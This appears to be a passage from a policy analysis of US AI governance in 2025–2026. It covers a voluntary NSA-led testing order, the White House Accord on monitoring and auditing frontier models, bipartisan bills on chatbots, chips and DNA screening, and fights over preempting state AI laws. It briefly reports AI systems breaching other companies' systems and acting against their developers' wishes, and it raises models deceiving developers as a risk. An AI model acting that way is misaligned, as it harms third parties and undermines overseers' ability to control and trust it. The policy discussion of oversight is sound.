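By the spring of 2026, the administration had a new reason to examine models before their release, because Anthropic's Mythos was good enough at hacking to raise fears of large-scale cyberattacks. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, cited Mythos to explain the administration's turn toward oversight and suggested that the coming midterm elections may also have contributed.

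Trump planned to sign an order on AI model testing in May but canceled the event, saying he worried the order had become a "blocker" to innovation (Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem*, 2026). A draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model. After objections from the industry and from David Sacks, the version Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days (PPC Land, 2026).

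Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, uses classified benchmarks to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners.

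A company finishing a model that finds flaws in banking software could ask the NSA for a decision, let the government examine the model for a month, then give it to selected banks so they could repair their systems before its public release. It could also release the model without doing any of this. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and it provides no penalty for a company that doesn't take part.

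The order resembles Biden's policy in giving the government an early look at powerful models. But its scope is narrower, because a model qualifies based only on its hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from safety, such as giving AI systems human values, to security against attacks. It also says the voluntary review could miss risks if major developers don't take part, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short.

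The work also moved from a civilian agency toward the intelligence agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the review and consult NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes. It proposes that models also be assessed by federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money.

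Soon after the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This arguably changed the program more than the renaming had, because a voluntary testing body has little influence except through what it publishes, and outsiders can't check unpublished results.

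Some of the objections came from Trump's own party. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He praised its work on DeepSeek and said open findings helped American researchers compete. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted AI oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026). Both asked for more openness, though Budd emphasized competition with China and Trahan emphasized accountability.

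The administration settled the details of the hacking tests by August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had breached those of other companies (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). It still had not published the testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the testing center would move to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

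The center still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. Outsiders can therefore learn how the center recommends running such tests, though not necessarily how a particular model performed.

### The Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign.

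The two-page Accord describes four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, including whether they break into systems they were not meant to enter. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems reported.

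The June order is about what people might do with a model that is good at hacking. The Accord also covers what a model might do against its developer's wishes. Several of the companies had reported such incidents over the summer.

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for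 hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, but the Accord creates no legal duty. The table compares the Accord with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | What developers do | Required? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rule, 2023 to January 2025 | Report large training runs and safety test results | Yes | The federal government |
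| Testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Give the testing center access to models | No, companies chose to sign | No regulator |
| June 2026 order | Offer covered models for up to 30 days | No | Nobody |
| The Accord, September 2026 | Set up internal checks, an outside audit and board review | No | The companies' own boards |

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might try to treat a broken promise under the Accord as deception. That would be hard to justify, since the companies made the promise to the president and not to their customers.

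Straight Arrow News reported that in June 2026 Commerce officials made Anthropic stop offering its two strongest models to foreign users on national security grounds. Because the government can restrict a company's sales in this way, the company may feel less free to refuse a voluntary review than the order's wording implies. But that pressure depends on who holds office and doesn't give the public a right to a test.

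Voluntary testing continued across the two administrations, but the legal duty to report ended. On this program, the parties have so far agreed only that the government may examine a model if its developer is willing.

### Why testing survived

Testing may have survived because officials recast it as a matter of security and competition with China, or because models became more dangerous and the companies wanted the government to test them. The timing gives some support to both explanations, but for different years.

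The testing program was most vulnerable in early 2025, when the administration was revoking Biden's policies and Vance was mocking safety talk. It may have survived because it was recast as a way to compete with China, since a body that found flaws in DeepSeek's models was useful to the administration. Budd defended CAISI on those grounds in his letter. A sudden rise in danger can't explain the program's survival, because Mythos came more than a year later.

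But company demand could also explain why the program survived 2025. In October 2024, before the election, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other companies and groups asked Congress to write the institute into law. The renamed center's role as industry's main contact suggests the administration saw it partly as a service to business.

Greater danger better explains why testing grew in 2026. The May agreements and the June order followed Mythos, and the Accord's language on unintended hacking followed a summer of such incidents. By then the industry was less united. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some companies felt the administration had suddenly withdrawn its support by planning to vet models, and that a few people even missed Biden's approach. Yet OpenAI proposed its own federal framework with evaluations for severe risks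 and outside audits (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Companies seem to have wanted testing that was predictable and not too long, which helps explain why the 90-day review became a 30-day one.

Britain's center-left Labour government made the same change of emphasis in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. Labour evidently saw advantages in the change, so it isn't only a way to win over Republicans. But British ministers may also have wanted to please the new administration in Washington, which would make their decision weaker evidence of that.

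Commerce Department records from early 2025 would be the most direct evidence of why the institute survived. If officials meant to close it until someone proposed a security mission for it, the new mission saved it. If they kept it because companies asked them to, the new name made little difference.

Without those records, the best evidence is how the government treats dangers that are hard to frame as security threats, such as a model that deceives its own developer, which is dangerous even if no criminal or foreign government is involved. Federal testers should take up deception as evidence of it accumulates if danger drives policy, but mostly stay with hacking and weapons if framing does. So far the June order covers only hacking, and the Accord leaves companies and their auditors to monitor alignment, which slightly favors the framing explanation.

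The task force may soon provide better evidence of whether federal testing will extend beyond the dangers that were easiest to describe as national security. In October it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force's 120 days run out in mid-February 2027. If the administration then has government evaluators test whether developers can control their models, federal testing will have moved beyond those dangers.

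## Why do children's safety, chip exports, and biological and nuclear risks attract both parties?

Security arguments helped federal model testing continue under a new president, but they have not led to a law requiring it. Congress has moved further on some narrower subjects. The table shows the furthest recorded step for each of the main measures.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Furthest step |
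|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch clause | States that humans must carry out launch decisions | Law, December 2024 |
| Take It Down Act | Bans publishing sexual images without consent, including AI fakes | Law, May 2025 |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking tools | In the final House text of the defense bill, December 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Passed the Senate, January 2026 |
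| GUARD and CHATBOT Acts | Restrict children's use of chatbots | Sponsors from both parties, no floor vote by June 2026 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Makes DNA suppliers screen their orders | Introduced by a senator from each party |

Five factors may explain why some of these issues moved faster than others: whether people can easily picture the harm, whether an agency or body of law already deals with it, how many companies would bear the cost, whether there is a foreign rival, and whether the measure would make government bigger.

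### Children and chatbots

The Take It Down Act covers adults as well as children, though its supporters often spoke about teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed the bill without objection in February 2025, the House passed it 409–2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19. It is the only enacted law among the selected AI bills in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

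The House vote is unusually good evidence of agreement because members voted on the bill by itself. But the bill required little that was new from Congress. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, and the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the removal rule. Google, Meta and TikTok supported the bill.

Critics worried about free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that 48 hours was too short to check a complaint, so platforms would delete lawful material to be safe. Trump added to the worry in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, because he said nobody was treated worse online than he was.

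Bills on chatbots raise the free speech problem more directly, because a chatbot's product is conversation. In September 2025, parents whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. The next month, he and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which in its original form would require companies to verify users' ages, bar minors from AI companions, and make chatbots regularly disclose that they are not human.

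In April 2026, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed the CHATBOT Act, which relies more on parents. It would require family accounts for children under 13, limit addictive features and ban targeted advertising to minors, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*. Steptoe says teenagers would need a parent's consent.

Courts have blocked many state laws on children's online safety under the First Amendment, and Senate staff told Axios that they wanted a bill that would survive. That may be hard. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that children have free speech rights too, and doubted that a state could punish companies for reaching children whose parents might disapprove. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025),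 it let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites.

The Texas decision gives the GUARD Act only limited support. The Court reasoned that minors have no right to see pornography and that adults could still get to it by proving their age. But much of what a companion chatbot tells a 16-year-old is lawful for a 16-year-old to read. The CHATBOT Act avoids a ban, but its consent rule could conflict with the 2011 decision. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI was not ready to treat it as speech at that early stage of the case.

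Agreement about harm to children has often not led to a law. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made social media companies take reasonable care to protect minors. The House never voted on it, partly because its Republican leaders had free speech concerns, and the bill expired.

The DEFIANCE Act addresses the same harm as the Take It Down Act by letting victims sue the people responsible, but it has fared quite differently in the same Congress. The Senate passed it in 2024, it expired, and the Senate passed it again in January 2026. Steptoe recorded no House vote on it by June, although the House did pass the KIDS Act, a broader package that would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not human.

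### Chips for China

A company needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, to sell an advanced AI chip to China. For years both parties wanted these licenses to be hard to get, because a shortage of advanced chips holds back Chinese AI developers. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, describes how the Trump administration abandoned that position. In April 2025 the administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just below the export limits, and reversed the ban a few months later. In December it decided to allow sales of the far more powerful H200, with a 25 percent tariff going to the Treasury.

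David Sacks defended the change by arguing that strict controls had helped Chinese chipmakers win customers. He preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips, which would give the United States leverage. His opponents thought the sales would help China catch up. Both sides therefore claimed to have the better plan for competing with China.

Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI Overwatch Act that same month. In the version his committee approved, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing a chip like the H200 for sale to China. Congress could then pass a resolution to block the sale. For stronger chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, the department would have to deny a license.

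The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) compares this review to the one Congress conducts for arms sales. The comparison also shows that the review is weak, because a president can veto a resolution of disapproval. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions on arms sales, Khawam notes, and none has blocked a sale. The arms sales review still has some influence, because the State Department generally holds back a sale when a senior committee member objects informally. The ban on Blackwell sales is much stronger, since it takes effect without another vote.

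The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–2 in January 2026, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Two Republicans voted no and a third voted "present". In the days before the vote, around a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the bill, two of them with the same typing error. Several called it a Democratic effort that would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" sales to China. Sacks shared a post calling the bill an assault on the president's authority and commented, "Correct." Mast blamed Nvidia for the campaign, but the company has not confirmed any connection.

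The influencers were trying to associate a Republican bill with Democrats. The students in Cohen's study would probably have been swayed, but almost none of the committee's Republicans were. Unlike ordinary voters who saw the posts, they had a Republican chairman to follow and could read the bill themselves.

The Chip Security Act met less resistance. It would make exporters take measures against smuggling, which could include location trackers in chips or on-site audits. The same committee approved it on March 26, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, gives a count of 42–0. The House Foreign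 Affairs Committee reported that Huizenga and his allies presented the bill as a way to carry out Trump's own AI Action Plan. That made it harder to portray the bill as an attack on the president.

The bill would also cost little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would require 10 more full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. The office does not count the extra licensing conditions as a new mandate on business, because exporters already need a license for these chips. Other companies that make or handle the chips would have to answer requests for information, but this would cost them less than $214 million a year, the office's threshold for a large mandate.

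### The defense bill and the Nvidia hearings

Supporters of chip controls had already tried once to attach them to a must-pass bill. In 2025 the Senate's defense bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators dropped it from the final version.

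In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's next defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The same effort included the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which is meant to stop allied countries from selling China certain chipmaking equipment. China objected to all three measures (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

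Nvidia's troubles then helped them. On December 1, 2026, House lawmakers questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for more than 11 hours. Two days later, he testified to the Senate Banking Committee about chip smuggling and about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's customers in Singapore. US officials have accused Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang told the senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

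Senators from both parties questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang sharply, though they did not all blame the same people. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut." Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, also wanted to know "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), a question about the Trump administration as much as about Nvidia.

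Republicans were willing to press the administration too. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Republicans did this even though Trump publicly supported Huang and had called him twice while he was briefly out of his job.

On December 8, a senior House Republican released a final defense bill that contained all three chip measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The committee had approved a two-year ban in January. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the MATCH Act had also been softened. The House had not yet voted on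 the bill, but The Business Times (2026), in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, expected Congress to pass the controls within days.

The Business Times credits the criticism of Huang with persuading lawmakers to support the package. That is plausible, but the testimony can't have persuaded Scott, who had approved including the bills before the public hearing began. The earlier revelations may have persuaded him.

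Final passage of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would be weak evidence of support for its chip controls. It is a must-pass bill, and its more than 4,000 pages also cover water projects, forests and the State Department.

### Synthetic DNA

To cause an epidemic with a chatbot's advice, someone still has to make the pathogen, which may involve ordering pieces of its DNA from a commercial supplier. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If one matches, they check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

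Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but not always well. In a test that Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt described in 2024, researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them.

Presidents of both parties have supported screening orders for synthetic DNA. Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. Trump revoked the order, but in May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. His AI Action Plan called for much the same requirement that July, but the officials missed the deadline. The delay seems to reflect the administration's failure to finish the work more than any dispute between the parties.

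A rule tied to research grants doesn't reach a customer who has no grant. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Anna Eshoo of California, both Democrats, proposed a general screening bill in 2023, but it expired with that Congress. In early 2026 Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican known for his hard line on national security, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen. Cotton's sponsorship suggests that screening can appeal to at least some Republicans as a defense measure.

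### Nuclear launch decisions

Section 1638 of the defense law that Biden signed in December 2024 contains a short statement that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that principle, a person must act before a weapon can launch.

This is the furthest any of the four subjects has advanced with so little dispute, but the statement is weak. It doesn't define a positive human action or set a penalty. In 2023 Markey, Lieu and two other representatives, including the Colorado Republican Ken Buck, had proposed a firmer rule. Their bill would have forbidden the government to spend money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but it never became law.

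The statement also described existing government policy, so Congress gave up almost nothing by agreeing to it. The Biden administration had promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop", and in November 2024 Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A better test of agreement between the parties would be a proposal to limit AI in the early warning systems used to alert a president to an attack, since the military might want AI there.

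The roll call on the 2024 defense law is very little evidence of who supported the statement. The House passed the law 281–140. Most Democrats opposed it, largely because another section restricted medical care for the transgender children of service members, so their votes don't show that they wanted computers to launch missiles.

### What the five questions explain

The answers differ quite a lot among the four subjects.

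| | Children | Chips | DNA screening | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm easy to picture? | Yes, with real victims | Fairly, through smuggling cases | Yes, as an epidemic | Yes |
| Existing agency or law? | Yes for images, little for chatbots | Yes, export licensing | Partly, through research grants | Yes, military command |
| Who bears the cost? | Many platforms and chatbot companies | A few large companies | Dozens of DNA suppliers | No companies |
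| Foreign rival? | No | China | Not mainly | Russia and China |
| Bigger government? | Slightly | About 10 staff for the Chip Security Act | New rules to enforce | No |

People can picture the harm fairly easily in all four cases, which may explain why these subjects reached Congress. Because this is true of all four, it can't explain why some measures advanced further than others. The subjects also have little to do with racial bias or policing, which divided state legislators.

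Existing law seems to matter more. The Take It Down Act, the nuclear statement and the chip bills all built on rules that the government already enforced or followed. The chatbot bills would create duties in an area with no established regulator, and courts might strike them down. But having a legal tradition to build on evidently isn't enough, since the DEFIANCE Act relies on ordinary lawsuits and the House still had not passed it by June 2026.

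A bill that affects only a few companies is easier for opponents of regulation to accept, but it can still be hard to pass. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that when a law's costs fall on a few and its benefits are widely shared, those few have a strong reason to fight it. Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars from export controls on chips and had influence with the president. Companies that build frontier models would be in a similar position if Congress required testing. Nvidia and the AI developers don't all agree about chip exports, however. Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports the controls, and American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips.

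Rivalry with China gave Republicans and Democrats a shared purpose on chips, but the Take It Down Act became law without a foreign rival. The rivalry also didn't settle what to do about chips, since Sacks used it to argue for selling them and Mast used it to argue against. Frontier testing could lead to a similar disagreement, where one senator may say that tests keep American models secure from China and another that they slow American companies down.

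Export controls that forbid a company to sell its best product in a huge market are a severe intervention, even if 10 extra officials can handle the paperwork. Republicans on the House committee accepted such a restriction almost unanimously. Their objection to big government may therefore be weaker when a restriction falls on trade with an adversary than when it falls on sales at home. If so, their support for export controls is poor evidence that they would let an agency delay a model's release to American customers.

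The history of chip controls also fits the pattern poorly. The five questions had much the same answers for the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators dropped in 2025, as for the three bills that reached the final House text a year later. In between, there was a series of smuggling cases, Nvidia lost goodwill in Congress, and lawmakers became more willing to defy the White House. The five questions may help predict whether both parties will sponsor a bill, but a president's opposition or a scandal at the right moment may decide whether it passes. Even the prediction about sponsorship is uncertain, since the pattern comes from only four subjects, which were chosen because they attract both parties.

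### Ball and Buchanan's proposal

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House, have tried to extend the agreement on chips to the testing of frontier models. They published a New York Times op-ed on May 4, 2026, excerpted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026). They argue that AI already poses "immediate risks to national security" and that the country is competing with authoritarian powers without a strong plan for AI's dangers. They believe both parties could support clear steps to deal with this.

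Ball and Buchanan recommend tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits for frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Many people would accept voluntary audits, so agreement on those might be pseudo-consensus. The two go further by asking for an enforceable duty, though this shows agreement only between them.

Ball's support is more surprising than Buchanan's, because he wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, has said that he "opposes literally almost all AI regulation". Like the unexpected supporters in Cohen's experiment, he may therefore be a better advocate for audits among Republicans than someone who favors regulation in general. But neither he nor Buchanan held office when they wrote, so they could agree without having to face lobbyists or primary voters.

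The five questions give very different results for their two recommendations, chip controls and outside audits of frontier models. Chip controls have a licensing agency, a clear rival and smuggling cases that anyone can understand. Audits have no comparable agency, and until the incidents of summer 2026 it was hard to point to a harm that an audit might have prevented. Someone would also have to decide who may audit and what happens if a company fails an audit, which brings back the argument about government power. Seven months after the op-ed, the chip controls were in the text of a must-pass bill, while outside audits were a voluntary commitment that six companies had made to the president.

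## Why does overriding state law divide people who agree on testing?

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, so anyone who writes a federal testing bill has to decide what happens to those laws. Some of the people who most want outside audits of AI companies have opposed bills requiring them only because the bills would override state law. Congress can debate chip exports without thinking much about the states, because the Constitution leaves foreign trade to the federal government.

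### Floors, ceilings and the line between building and using

How far federal law preempts, or overrides, state law depends mainly on what Congress writes. Congress can set a federal floor, which states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which they may not. It can also bar states from regulating a subject and set no federal rule in its place, which is what people usually mean by a moratorium.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the government, and New York gives them 72 hours. If Congress set a 15-day deadline but let states set stricter ones, a company would still owe New York a report within 72 hours. If the federal deadline overrode stricter state ones, New York's would lapse, and the state could not bring it back even if 15 days proved too slow. So a federal law can improve safety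 in most of the country and still weaken it in a state that had stricter rules.

Many proposals try to give Congress control over development, meaning how companies train and test a model before release, and states control over use, meaning what happens once an employer, a hospital or a child has it. This division makes sense because a company usually builds one model for the whole country, while its uses are often local.

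A state rule about how AI is used can force a change in how it is developed. For example, if a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm in conversations with minors, a company may be able to comply only by retraining the model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects judges to look at what such a law does rather than how it is worded. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which federal law barred California from adding its own rules for slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court also struck down California's ban on selling meat produced in breach of those rules, because the ban worked "as a command to slaughterhouses".

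### What 99 senators agreed on

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that imposed criminal penalties and laws that made AI easier to build or use. The House passed the bill 215–214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had, which would have been enough to defeat it.

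Senate budget rules exclude provisions that have little to do with money, so Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, still objected. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she wanted states to be able to have laws on children's safety. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted both kinds of law, but only if the laws did not place an undue burden on AI. Critics said this condition would make the exemptions meaningless. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and proposed removing the moratorium.

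On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the provision out, with Cruz himself in the majority. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The number is misleading, as Cruz's vote shows. He still wanted preemption, but he had lost, and there was little point in defending a provision that was about to be removed. Most Democrats had never wanted preemption. Blackburn objected that Congress had offered nothing in exchange for the state laws, and she later drafted her own bill to create "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Her office presented the bill as a way to put Trump's policy on state laws into statute. The vote also left the law unchanged, so no senator had to accept a new duty for companies or a new power for an agency. The result is strong evidence that senators would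 not defend a moratorium with no federal rule behind it, but we can learn almost nothing from it about which federal rule they would accept.

Republican leaders tried again that fall with the annual defense bill. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose it, and noted that 38 states had adopted around 100 AI measures that year. Some Republicans also objected, and opposition from the left alone would not have been enough to stop it. The party's leaders had given up by early December, although PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025) described intense pressure from the White House.

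### The president tries without Congress

In a November 2025 post, Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*). With the defense bill no longer an option, he signed an executive order on December 11 that sought a "minimally burdensome" national policy (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

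The order could not cancel a state law by itself, so it relied on putting pressure on states. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to look for ways to use their existing powers against state rules. The order also called for White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that was not to override state laws on child safety.

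Officials from both parties resisted, though more Democrats than Republicans did. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's Democratic attorney general threatened to sue. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the communications commission's part in the effort. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has fought each step since and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The group is right about presidents, but an agency can sometimes override state law if Congress has given it the authority to do so. Congress has never clearly given any agency authority over AI models.

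Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The order may still have discouraged some legislators from introducing bills, but that effect is hard to measure.

### The frontier laws at stake

The three state frontier laws are very similar. Each requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The laws differ mainly on the points below, taken from the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison.

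| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit required | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Its passage is weak evidence of how Republicans view frontier rules, because Democrats held three-quarters of the seats in both chambers and didn't need Republican votes.

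New York is more informative. The RAISE Act passed the state Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22 in June 2025. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members must have voted yes. The bill they voted for was stronger than the one that became law, as it would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had that provision removed and brought the text closer to California's before she signed the bill about a week after Trump's order.

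Many Republicans voted for an enforceable limit on releasing models, which is more support than we would expect from a pseudo-consensus. This is limited evidence, because a minority party in a state legislature risks little by supporting a bill that will pass anyway. But Republicans were also in the minority in Colorado, and they voted against its insurance law.

The state laws also provide real but limited protection. Bullock observes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the states' more modest bills, which mirrored existing industry practice, became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

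### When a Republican state wants its own rule

Republican legislators have proposed bills on frontier AI too. In Michigan, Representative Sarah Lightner introduced one in 2025 that included outside audits. The clearest conflict with the White House came in Utah, where Republicans control the whole state government. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, sponsored a bill in 2026 that would have made frontier developers publish plans for public safety and for protecting children, and would have protected employees who reported dangers.

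White House officials told Utah's legislators that they opposed the bill and did not think amendments could fix it. The bill did not become law. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists direct pressure on Republican allies in Utah and Florida as one of the administration's three main tactics, along with the attempts in Congress and the executive order.

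It is hard to say how much the message mattered, since many bills fail without federal opposition. But it was an unusually strong party cue. A Republican legislator in Utah could no longer support the bill as an ordinary conservative measure for families, because the party's leader had declared it contrary to his program. The bill's requirements were no harsher than California's.

### The three-year clause in the Great American AI Act

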